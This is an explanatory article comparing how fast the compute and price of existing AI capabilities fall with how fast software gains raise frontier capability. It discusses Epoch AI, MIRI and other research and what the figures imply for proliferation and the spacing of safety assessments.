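# Falling cost of existing AI capabilities versus efficiency gains at the frontier

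## Two ways AI becomes more efficient, and two risks that follow

Efficiency in artificial intelligence (AI) is how much a model can do for the computing power, data and money needed to build or run it. As efficiency improves, existing abilities become cheaper and the best models gain abilities that no model had before.

OpenAI's models provide an example of each. In January 2025, one of its reasoning models could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye (2026) put the fall at 725-fold in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the other kind of advance because it had abilities that no customer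 could have bought a year earlier at any price. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) cite its abilities in mathematical reasoning and coding, which nobody had seen in a model before.

For some time, researchers described both kinds of advance with one figure, the factor by which better methods cut the computing needed for a given result. Anyone planning for the risks of AI needs two figures, one to help estimate how soon an ability will spread and another to help estimate how much the best models may improve between safety tests.

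### Compute, benchmarks and indices

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For language models, a common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. GPT-4's training run was the first to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

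Inference means running a trained model, and it costs money at every use. The 30 cents per question was an inference cost. Training and inference costs don't necessarily fall together, because a developer can train a smaller model and let it reason longer over each answer. The catch-up rate is the factor by which the training compute needed for an existing capability falls each year. The price decline is the factor by which the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls each year.

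Price figures depend heavily on what the analyst counts. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, the full report behind the GPQA example, found that prices had fallen by an average of 13-fold a year since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index of posted prices adjusted for model quality and found that it roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026 (a fall of 0.73 log points a year). Zhu also found that the buyer's price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than tokens got cheaper. The 725-fold figure is sound for the price of one exam score, but it would be a poor guide to the price of AI work in general.

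GPQA Diamond is a benchmark: a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark can register progress only within a limited range of difficulty. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though GPT-2 is much the better model, and at the easy end two strong models can both score close to 100%. A capability index gets round this by joining many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks to the equation

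$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$, $\alpha_b$ a slope that reflects how widely the difficulty of its tasks varies, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that never sat the same test can then be compared through other models that link the tests.

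The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a rescaled and regularly updated version of the same method. Epoch AI set its scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. A single score hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the method predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than it predicted on one that uses images. This matters if the ability people fear is narrow, because a model could become much better at breaking into computers, for example, while its ECI score barely changed.

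### The single number

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance that a training method yields from a given amount of training compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) held performance fixed and measured how much less compute newer methods needed to reach it. Their baseline was AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 classified ImageNet photographs more accurately than any earlier system. They were then at OpenAI, and they trained later designs, mostly from existing open-source code, until each matched AlexNet's accuracy of including the right label in its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They calculated the training compute for each design by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in a pass through the data and by the number of passes.

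By 2019, a design called EfficientNet-b0 could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training data, and each pass took half the operations. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months for seven years. Over the same period, hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have gained 11-fold. Efficiency rose faster in machine translation, increasing 61-fold in three years.

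The 44-fold gain is sensitive to training choices. Reducing the step size more smoothly during training often increased the measured gain by a factor of two to four. If AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, with almost the same accuracy, the measured gain would have been 30-fold.

Hernandez and Brown also combined the efficiency gain with the growth in computing budgets. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and efficiency on the AlexNet task rose 25-fold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a reference date, so they estimated that it grew 7.5 million-fold. By that estimate, a researcher with 2012 methods would have needed 7.5 million times the compute of the largest 2012 runs to reach the results of 2018 by scaling alone. Nobody ran that experiment, and they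 called this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI studied the same question with a hundred computer vision models and found that the fixed-performance method's estimate of the pace of progress could vary about tenfold with the choice of performance threshold. Algorithmic gains look small if the threshold is easy, because the old methods could have reached it with modestly more compute, and enormous if it is hard, because the old methods might have needed almost unlimited compute. Erdil and Besiroglu's own statistical model estimated that effective compute doubled every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes the earlier estimate of 16 months.

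Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, carried the statistical approach over to text. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of English text. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data, to which they added a term for the calendar year:

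$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\,\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,\beta}}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \quad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $L$ is the error in predicting the next token, $E$ the part of it that no model can remove, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of data; $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The exponentials make a parameter or a token count for more in year $Y$ than in the reference year $Y_0$, and the fitted values of $a$ and $b$ give the pace of progress. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is close to a threefold reduction each year.

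This figure covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later fine-tuning and training in step-by-step reasoning, and it cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. Applied to the whole period from 2014 to 2023, it implies a 22,000-fold gain, but Ho and colleagues warned that they saw no gain of that size in their data. They did not take the figure as evidence that a very small model with modern methods could match a very large one. They estimated that growth in compute accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance.

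Both results are now history. AlexNet's successors stop in 2019 and the language data in 2023, and more recent estimates tend to be higher.

### What the number had merged

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter explains the single-number view with a graph of capability against training compute. Better software shifts the curve to the left. The horizontal distance between the old and new curves is the reduction in the compute needed for a given capability, and the vertical distance is the extra capability from a given amount of compute. If the curve only slides sideways, without changing shape, one factor is enough to work out both.

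Curves can also change slope, so the size of an efficiency gain can depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Measurements on small models can therefore misstate the gain for large ones, and a developer with a small budget may not be able to get the gain measured at the largest scale.

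Later work therefore treats the catch-up rate and the frontier software gain separately. The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at a given date. The frontier software gain is how much improvements in algorithms and data raise the capability of the best models, expressed as the factor by which compute would have had to increase to have the same effect. Researchers can estimate the catch-up rate from records of release dates, test scores and estimated training compute. To measure the frontier software gain, they need to know what older methods would have achieved with amounts of compute that no one ever used with them. They usually estimate this by training small models with the old methods, fitting a scaling law and extrapolating, sometimes over several orders of magnitude.

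### How long until it spreads, and how far before the next test

Pilz and colleagues connected efficiency to risk before most of these measurements existed. They wrote performance as a function of money spent, $p = f_a(f_h(i))$. Here $f_h$ gives the amount of compute an investment $i$ buys, which depends on hardware prices, and $f_a$ gives the performance achieved with that compute, which depends on algorithms. When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less, which they called the access effect, and a given investment buys more performance, which they called the performance effect.

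They then described how an unspecified "Capability X" spreads across three kinds of actor. The largest investors in compute reach it first. As efficiency improves, companies with moderate budgets can train a model that has it, and eventually so can individuals. By then the largest investors have more capable models. If X is dangerous, it appears first in a handful of companies that a government could in principle oversee, and later spreads to too many actors to monitor.

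The proliferation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its availability to a given wider group of actors. Defenders can use that time to repair software or prepare medical countermeasures. Any estimate of the buffer has to name the group, because the buffer for a well-funded company differs from the buffer for a person with one graphics card. The buffer's length also depends on more than training cost. Developers sometimes publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify without bearing the cost of training. Thieves may also copy a model that its developer meant to keep private. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

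The other risk is that leading developers' best models may advance too far between safety assessments. A developer that finds a model safe in March may have a considerably stronger one by September. The frontier-jump buffer is the margin left below a danger threshold to allow for progress before the next assessment. It is measured in capability, unlike the proliferation buffer, which is a length of time.

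Ho and colleagues found that the frontier of released models rose by about 0.55 units a year on the original scale of their index, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With six months between assessments, the average advance would be a little under 0.3 units, about a quarter of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A margin of that size would be too small, because single releases can jump well above the trend and developers have stronger models before they release them. The 0.55 figure also includes the effect of larger training runs, which a margin based only on the frontier software gain would not cover.

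Many people who distinguish the two rates think software gains are slower at the frontier. One argument for this is that followers can train their models on the outputs of the leader's stronger model, a technique called distillation, while the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

Hernandez and Brown suggested the opposite, that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards. They measured gains only from AlexNet onwards, so they missed any compute that AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up earlier systems. In a thought experiment, they guessed that bringing an early game-playing program up to the level of AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, could have taken at least a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo used. The fixed-performance method cannot detect such gains, and a low figure for the frontier may partly reflect this omission.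 The claim that efficiency improves more slowly at the frontier therefore needs testing. If it is wrong, a developer that relies on it will leave too small a margin between tests.

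## How one improvement lowers cost and raises capability

In the simplest model of AI progress, the catch-up rate and the frontier software gain are equal, so it makes a good baseline for asking whether they really differ. Capability rises by a fixed number of points whenever training compute grows tenfold, and better methods and data add further points over time:

$$C = k\,\log_{10} F + b(t)$$

Here $C$ is capability on an index such as the ECI, $F$ is training compute in FLOP, $k$ is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and $b(t)$ is the contribution of methods and data at date $t$. Ho and colleagues used this equation, written with natural logarithms, to estimate software progress from their index. The equation is a straight line on a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute. Better methods raise $b$, which moves the whole line up without changing its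 slope.

Suppose $b$ rises by $\Delta b$. A developer that is content with its present capability can now use less compute. The old and new models are equally capable when

$$k\log_{10}F_{\text{old}} + b = k\log_{10}F_{\text{new}} + b + \Delta b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{F_{\text{old}}}{F_{\text{new}}} = 10^{\Delta b/k}$$

This ratio is the horizontal distance between the old and new lines. If $\Delta b$ is one year's improvement, the ratio is the catch-up rate.

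A developer that keeps its compute unchanged gains $\Delta b$ points instead, which is the vertical distance. With the old methods, it would have had to multiply its compute by a factor $G$ to gain those points. Since $k\log_{10}G = \Delta b$, $G = 10^{\Delta b/k}$. This factor is the frontier software gain, and it equals the catch-up rate.

The two rates match because the model assumes that the lines are parallel, which those of the transformer and the LSTM were not.

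### A leader and a follower

Let $k$ be 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and let efficiency improve tenfold a year, so that $b$ rises by 10 points a year. A leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and scores 150. A follower trains with one hundredth of that compute, a drop of two factors of ten, so it scores 20 points lower, at 130.

| Year | Follower, 10²⁴ FLOP | Leader, 10²⁶ FLOP | Leader, if its compute grows fivefold a year |
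|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 | 140 | 160 | 167 |
| 2 | 150 | 170 | 184 |
| 3 | 160 | 180 | 201 |

After two years, the follower reaches 150, the leader's starting score. The compute needed for that score has fallen a hundredfold, but the leader has reached 170 with the same compute as before. The follower stays two years and 20 points behind. If the leader also buys more compute, the gap in points widens, but the follower still reaches 150 after two years.

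If efficiency instead improves a hundredfold a year, the follower needs only one year to reach 150, but the leader is still 20 points ahead at that point. Faster progress shortens the delay without narrowing the gap. It also doubles the leader's advance between annual safety assessments, from 10 points to 20. In this model, faster software progress makes both risks worse, and a high catch-up rate is not evidence that the leader is losing its lead.

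### Factors and points

Published rates of progress use different units. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives its headline figure as a factor of compute. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI score among released models has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. To tell which rate is faster, we would need to know how many ECI points a tenfold increase in compute adds.

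To estimate $k$, Ho and colleagues looked at families of models that one developer had trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The average slope was 0.168 units of their index per natural-log unit of compute, or 0.39 per tenfold increase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI, and comparing that gap with the gap on Ho and colleagues' index gives a rough conversion between the two scales. By that conversion, $k$ is about 9 to 11 ECI points, so the 10 in the example is realistic, although the slopes for individual families correspond to about 7 to 14 points.

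That range makes a large difference. A 60-fold efficiency gain adds about 12 points if $k$ is 7 and about 25 if $k$ is 14. Similarly, a gain of 14 points a year is equivalent to a 100-fold increase in compute if $k$ is 7, but only a tenfold increase if $k$ is 14. Those 14 points also include the effect of larger training runs. If frontier compute grew fivefold a year, software would account for a factor of between 2 and 20. The comparison is also weaker because the 60-fold figure comes from a different capability index, which may space the follower's and leader's scores differently.

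Ho and colleagues' estimate is just as sensitive to the slope $k$. They found that $b$ rose by 0.297 units a year among frontier models, excluding distilled ones. With the average slope, efficiency grows by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about sixfold, each year. The LLaMA 2 slope gives a fourfold gain and the LLaMA 3.1 slope a 20-fold gain. When the slope is flatter, extra compute accounts for less of the observed improvement and software accounts for more. They distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

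They also measured each distance directly. For the horizontal distance, they tracked the least compute used by any model within a narrow band of capability. That minimum fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year depending on the band, with a median of about 10. For the vertical distance, they tracked the best score among models trained with similar amounts of compute. That score rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4.

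If the lines are parallel, a tenfold saving in compute and a gain of 0.4 units are the same shift, so a tenfold increase in compute should raise capability by 0.4 units. That is very close to the 0.39 from the LLaMA families, which is mildly encouraging, but with ranges this wide the agreement could easily be luck. Ho and colleagues considered the direct method unreliable. One of their examples is GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the gain would be 244-million-fold.

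### Who gets a capability, and when

Pilz and colleagues call the horizontal distance the access effect and the vertical distance the performance effect, but they measure in dollars instead of FLOP, which means that hardware improvements count too. The computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, or grown about 1.4-fold a year, so a tenfold annual gain in efficiency would cut the cost of training about 14-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

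Their formal model does not need straight lines. If $f_c^{\,t}(i)$ is the performance that an investment $i$ buys at time $t$, the model requires only that

$$f_c^{\,t+1}(i) > f_c^{\,t}(i)$$

This shows that access widens while the best performance rises, but not how fast either happens or whether both happen at the same rate.

In this model, a dangerous "Capability X" reaches the largest investors first, then companies with moderate budgets and eventually individuals. Heim and Pilz's summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, adds that by the time those companies reach X, the largest investors may have reached a more dangerous capability, Y. If X requires a score of 155 in the example above, the leader reaches it after six months and the follower after two and a half years, when the leader is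 at 175.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a technical measure such as prediction error, from capability, the tasks a model can do. Performance improves smoothly, but a capability can appear over a small range of compute, as three-digit addition did in language models. They call this a threshold effect. Most threshold effects are rapid rather than instantaneous. For example, small language models struggled to write coherent sentences, and larger ones gradually became good enough for chatbots. Until efficiency improves further, the largest investors may be the only ones with the new capability. Thresholds also complicate safety margins, because a five-point advance might change very little or might bring a new dangerous ability.

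The basic model assumes that each actor's investment stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax each of these assumptions.

Investment has grown. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. Rising spending by the leaders widens their lead, as in the last column of the table.

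Developers also keep some of their methods secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. If the follower in the example learned of each improvement a year late, it would be 30 points behind instead of 20 and would need three years to reach 150.

The assumption that actors use only their own models matters most for the proliferation buffer. Customers can pay to use a leader's model, though the developer can monitor them and cut them off. Developers can't do this with users of open-weight models, such as Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. In both cases, an estimate based on training costs alone will overstate the length of the buffer.

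Large investors may not always be the first to reach a new capability. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of GPT-3's compute. A specialised model trained with so little compute could pose a biological risk that nobody had seen in a frontier language model.

### When the leader reaches a ceiling

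A leader cannot keep its advantage on a task once there is no useful improvement left to make. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement has hardly mattered since. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Some ceilings are technical, because a model has learned everything it can about a task from its data. Researchers had found this kind only in a simplified experiment, and they thought most applications were far from it. Other ceilings are practical, as with a voice-controlled device that accepts a fixed list of commands and so gains nothing from recognising rarer words.

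Suppose the scale in the example stopped at 160. The leader would reach the ceiling after one year and the follower after three, so the gap would stay at 20 points for a year and then shrink to zero. The follower would still reach 150 after two years, so a ceiling limits the leader's progress without slowing the fall in the cost of existing capabilities.

The leader may keep a commercial advantage even after competitors catch up on performance, because it may have built its models into products that customers find hard to leave. In directly competitive uses such as financial trading, a tiny remaining edge can also be worth a great deal.

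### Why small developers might catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap will close even if the leaders keep increasing their spending. By "meek" models they mean those trained or run on a small budget. Their argument starts from a scaling law for the error in predicting text:

$$L(C_{\text{eff}}) = 1070\,C_{\text{eff}}^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

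$C_{\text{eff}}$ is effective compute and 1.7 is the error that no amount of compute can remove. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable error by about 30%, so each increase removes less error than the last.

They compare two developers that each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, and both developers benefit. One keeps its budget at $1,000, so its effective compute grows about fourfold a year. The other also spends 3.6 times more each year, and its effective compute grows 14-fold. The difference in error is

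$$\Delta L = A\,(g_a g_h)^{-\alpha t}\,C_0^{-\alpha} - A\,(g_a g_h g_i)^{-\alpha t}\,C_0^{-\alpha}$$

where $g_a$, $g_h$ and $g_i$ are the yearly growth factors for algorithms, hardware and investment, $C_0$ is the starting compute, $A$ is 1070 and $\alpha$ is 0.155. Both terms shrink towards zero, the leader's faster. The gap therefore opens and then closes. With these figures it peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.09 after ten, when the leader is spending more than $300 million and the follower still $1,000.

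The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older scaling law, in which error falls more slowly as compute grows, Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years. They found the same rise and fall in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The leader's advantage lasted longer on tasks that required several correct answers in a row.

The evidence from real models is mixed. The gap in test scores between the best models overall and the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed sharply. But when models were compared by size, as a stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or possibly wider. The price comparison is weak support for the claim about training, because a cheap model may perform well due to distillation from an expensive one.

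A small difference in average prediction error can also hide a large difference in ability. Few words in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that learns to calculate may barely reduce its average error. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, or to training on AI-generated data, both of which are large exceptions. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top ECI score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two, and that the speedup roughly coincided with the spread of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning at leading developers.

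### The scale decides whether the gap closes

After ten years, the leader's spending is more than 300,000 times the follower's, or about 5.5 tenfold steps. On the scale used in the leader-and-follower example, each step is worth 10 points, so the leader is about 55 points ahead and the gap is still growing. On the error scale, the gap has been closing for more than six years. The developers have the same compute in both cases, so the results differ because the scales measure the value of what compute achieves differently.

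All three authors of the "meek" argument took part in a follow-up that works out the conditions. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap eventually disappears even though one developer's effective compute grows exponentially faster than the other's. Formally, for a measure $P$ and any growth factors $b > a > 1$,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\big] = 0$$

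They call all other measures "mighty". (Their $b$ is a growth factor, unrelated to $b(t)$ above.) They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek, since both developers end up arbitrarily close to the same value. A measure without a limit, if its growth is reasonably regular, is meek only when it grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, where $C$ is compute. Capability in the simple model is mighty because it grows with $\log C$, which is much faster.

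Pilz and colleagues' basic case is less demanding because investment is constant and the leader's compute stays a fixed multiple of the follower's. On a scale that grows with $\log C$, the gap then stays constant, at 20 points in the example. On any scale that flattens out relative to $\log C$, the follower gradually catches up. So leaders keep their lead only while each tenfold increase in compute adds as much value as the last.

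The gap between the same two models can be small on one measure and large on a closely related one. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that a model completes half the time. They start a leader and a fixed-budget follower together at GPT-4's level in March 2023 and let the follower move along the leader's trend at 55% of its speed. By their formula, ten years later the leader completes almost 100% of one-hour tasks and the follower 97%, but the leader's time horizon is about 14,000 hours, or seven working years, while the follower's is 67 hours. These figures assume a steady trend and are illustrations, not forecasts.

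The gap on one-hour tasks also grows before it shrinks. After five years the success rates are 96% and 69%, so the leader can have a substantial advantage for years even on a measure that eventually converges. Secret methods would prolong that advantage, but Fogelson and colleagues find that they would not prevent convergence on a bounded measure as long as some progress still reached everyone.

The right measure of a dangerous capability depends on how the harm arises. A model might do most of its damage once it can reliably guide a novice through a particular step in making a weapon. Success at that step has an upper limit, so small developers will eventually match the leaders, and the leaders' further progress does not make the step any safer. Other measures of harm, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit, have no obvious limit. Some harms depend on staying ahead of defenders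 who are also improving, where even a small lead can keep its value.

The two views disagree much less about the proliferation buffer than about the leaders' advantage. A follower with a fixed budget reaches any given level of capability at the same time whether or not the gap closes, because the timing depends only on the follower's own compute and methods. The frontier-jump buffer depends more on the scale used to measure capability. A developer that tracks its models with a nearly saturated benchmark will see shrinking gains, even if the length and difficulty of the tasks the models can complete are growing as fast as ever.

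## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

The faster the cost of today's capability falls, the sooner a follower with a fixed budget can match today's best model. Estimates of the yearly fall in training compute or the price of use range from less than twofold to several hundredfold. Researchers disagree partly because they have little data and partly because they have measured different things.

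### The least compute that reaches a score

The threefold yearly fall that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 is based on data that end in 2023, before developers began training models to reason step by step. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis of newer models by its researcher Aaron Scher. Scher measured capability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index then averaged ten benchmarks. For training compute, Scher used only the Epoch AI estimates that Epoch AI rated as confident or likely.

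Scher chose a score, such as 20, and listed every model that reached it in order of release. He kept only the models that used less training compute than every earlier one on the list. These models show the least compute known to reach that score at each date. He fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date, and its slope gives the yearly reduction. He repeated this for scores at five-point intervals.

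| Score | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× |
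| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 5.7× |

The median is a 16-fold fall each year, so the compute needed halves every 2.9 months. A plain average of the factors would be about 2,500, but almost all of that comes from the score of 45. Scher instead averaged the slopes, which are logarithms, and weighted each score by how much he trusted it. He gave no weight to scores above 45. The weighted mean is a 57-fold fall each year, which he rounded to 60 for the title.

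The score of 45 still strongly influences that mean. Without it, the same weights would give about 25-fold. The line for that score covers only seven months and begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week after Grok 3 came out, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same score with far less compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week, so Grok 3 had probably used much more compute than the score required.

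The lowest scores have a different problem, which is that the data contain no weaker models from before 2023. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is therefore the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3 in 2022, but Scher had no estimate of its compute. Because the line for a score of 5 starts with a model far better than it needed to be, the later fall looks steeper. Scher gave the lowest scores less weight for this reason.

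He also tried other selections of models. With only the most confident compute estimates, the weighted mean was 47-fold and the median 13-fold. With every available estimate, they were 55-fold and 70-fold. The mean is fairly stable, but the median can change a lot, even though medians are usually less sensitive to outliers. Ho and colleagues did a similar count on Epoch AI's index with fewer models and found a median of about tenfold.

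### How much one model can change the result

Because the method uses the lowest compute at each score, it is more sensitive to underestimates of compute than to overestimates. If a database understates a model's compute, that model may set a false record and lower the whole trend line. A model whose compute is overstated usually drops off the list of records without affecting the result, unless it was the first to reach the score. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year because a couple of models had mistaken compute estimates, which he then corrected.

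To see how much single models still mattered, Scher removed each record-setting model in turn, worked out which models would then hold the records, and fitted the line again. At a score of 20, the yearly fall ranged from 8-fold to 33-fold, and at 40, from 8.5-fold to almost 17,000-fold. At 10, with only three models, it ranged from 1.15-fold to 10 million-fold. At every other score he tested, the fall was about eightfold or more, whichever model he removed. The test is good evidence that the fall was faster than threefold a year, but it gives little reason to prefer 60-fold to 16-fold.

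Scher also compared two open-weight models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher added 10% for later training, for a total of 8.6 × 10²⁴. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and did better on most tests in its reasoning mode. It took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an 11-fold reduction. A reduction of that size should take 7.1 months on the 60-fold trend and a little over ten months on the 16-fold trend.

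Scher chose this pair partly because both models were near the efficiency record at release, so their progress may not be typical. Reasoning training accounts for much of the newer model's higher scores. But the 11-fold saving is not just a result of letting the newer model think for longer, because the two base models, without that training, were also very close in ability.

The newer model took one-eleventh as much compute to train as the older one, but it cost more to run on the Artificial Analysis tests. It produced about 60 million tokens in completing them, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Scher estimates that the tests cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one, an 11-fold increase.

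### Objections and forecasts

One critic who debated the analysis with Scher online first argued that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, explained most of the result. Many people in the field believe that both models' developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look efficient beside them. The critic suggested separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

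When Scher reran the analysis without the suspect models, the weighted mean fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. He pointed out that costs also fell steeply at scores of 30, 35 and 40, where neither model was on the line. The critic accepted that the claim had been wrong, but noted that removing one or two models had still lowered the mean considerably, and preferred the median.

Scher conceded that OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first and may have used less compute, but no good estimate of its compute existed. If o1 did use less, the line at 45 would start lower and fall more gently. The critic expected that missing proprietary models would more often make the decline look too slow, which is plausible because some of them may have set later records that only their developers can see.

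The critic also thought that such erratic slopes showed the method was unreliable. When Scher included less certain compute estimates, the line for a score of 50 implied a yearly fall by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. Scher agreed that no particular number deserved much confidence, but argued that even most of the low results were above the threefold rate he had previously believed.

Developers increasingly tune models to well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Scher accepted that both could make the cost appear to fall faster than it does. The index also included tests in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Hardly anyone trained models to do this in 2023, so the index may understate how useful GPT-4 was for the work people gave it then.

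They disagreed more about reasoning models, which can reach a given score with less training compute because they use more compute on each answer. Scher saw this as ordinary algorithmic progress, like the invention of the transformer. The critic replied that training compute had been a good proxy for total cost only until reasoning models appeared. Scher thought running costs mattered little for catastrophic risk. He cited research in which language models developed working software exploits for about $24 each, which many criminals could easily afford. The critic thought running costs did matter for the hardest tasks that models could usefully do.

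The critic eventually agreed that threefold was too low but still thought Scher's method overstated the rate. After weighing other evidence as well, Scher estimated a 20-fold fall each year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Despite their long argument, Scher and the critic made similar forecasts of the least compute that any model would have used to reach 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. Their baseline was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model that scored 65.9 in September 2025 after training with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a reduction of about 13-fold, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

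It is unclear whether either forecast came true, because Artificial Analysis has since changed its index. A score of 65 now requires a much more capable model than it did in 2025, so a small model that scores below 65 today could have reached 65 on the old version. A fair check would require running the 2025 tests on recent small models whose training compute is known.

### What goes into a price

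Most people who use a capability pay someone else to run the model. The price of a completed task can be written as

$$P = T \times O \times H \times M$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens the model processes for the task, $O$ the operations per token, $H$ the hardware cost of an operation and $M$ the seller's markup. A markup of 1.25 means a price 25% above cost, and a markup below 1 means that the seller is subsidising the buyer. The price per token is $O \times H \times M$. Yearly changes in the four terms multiply, so if tokens become ten times cheaper and a task takes five times as many, the task becomes only twice as cheap.

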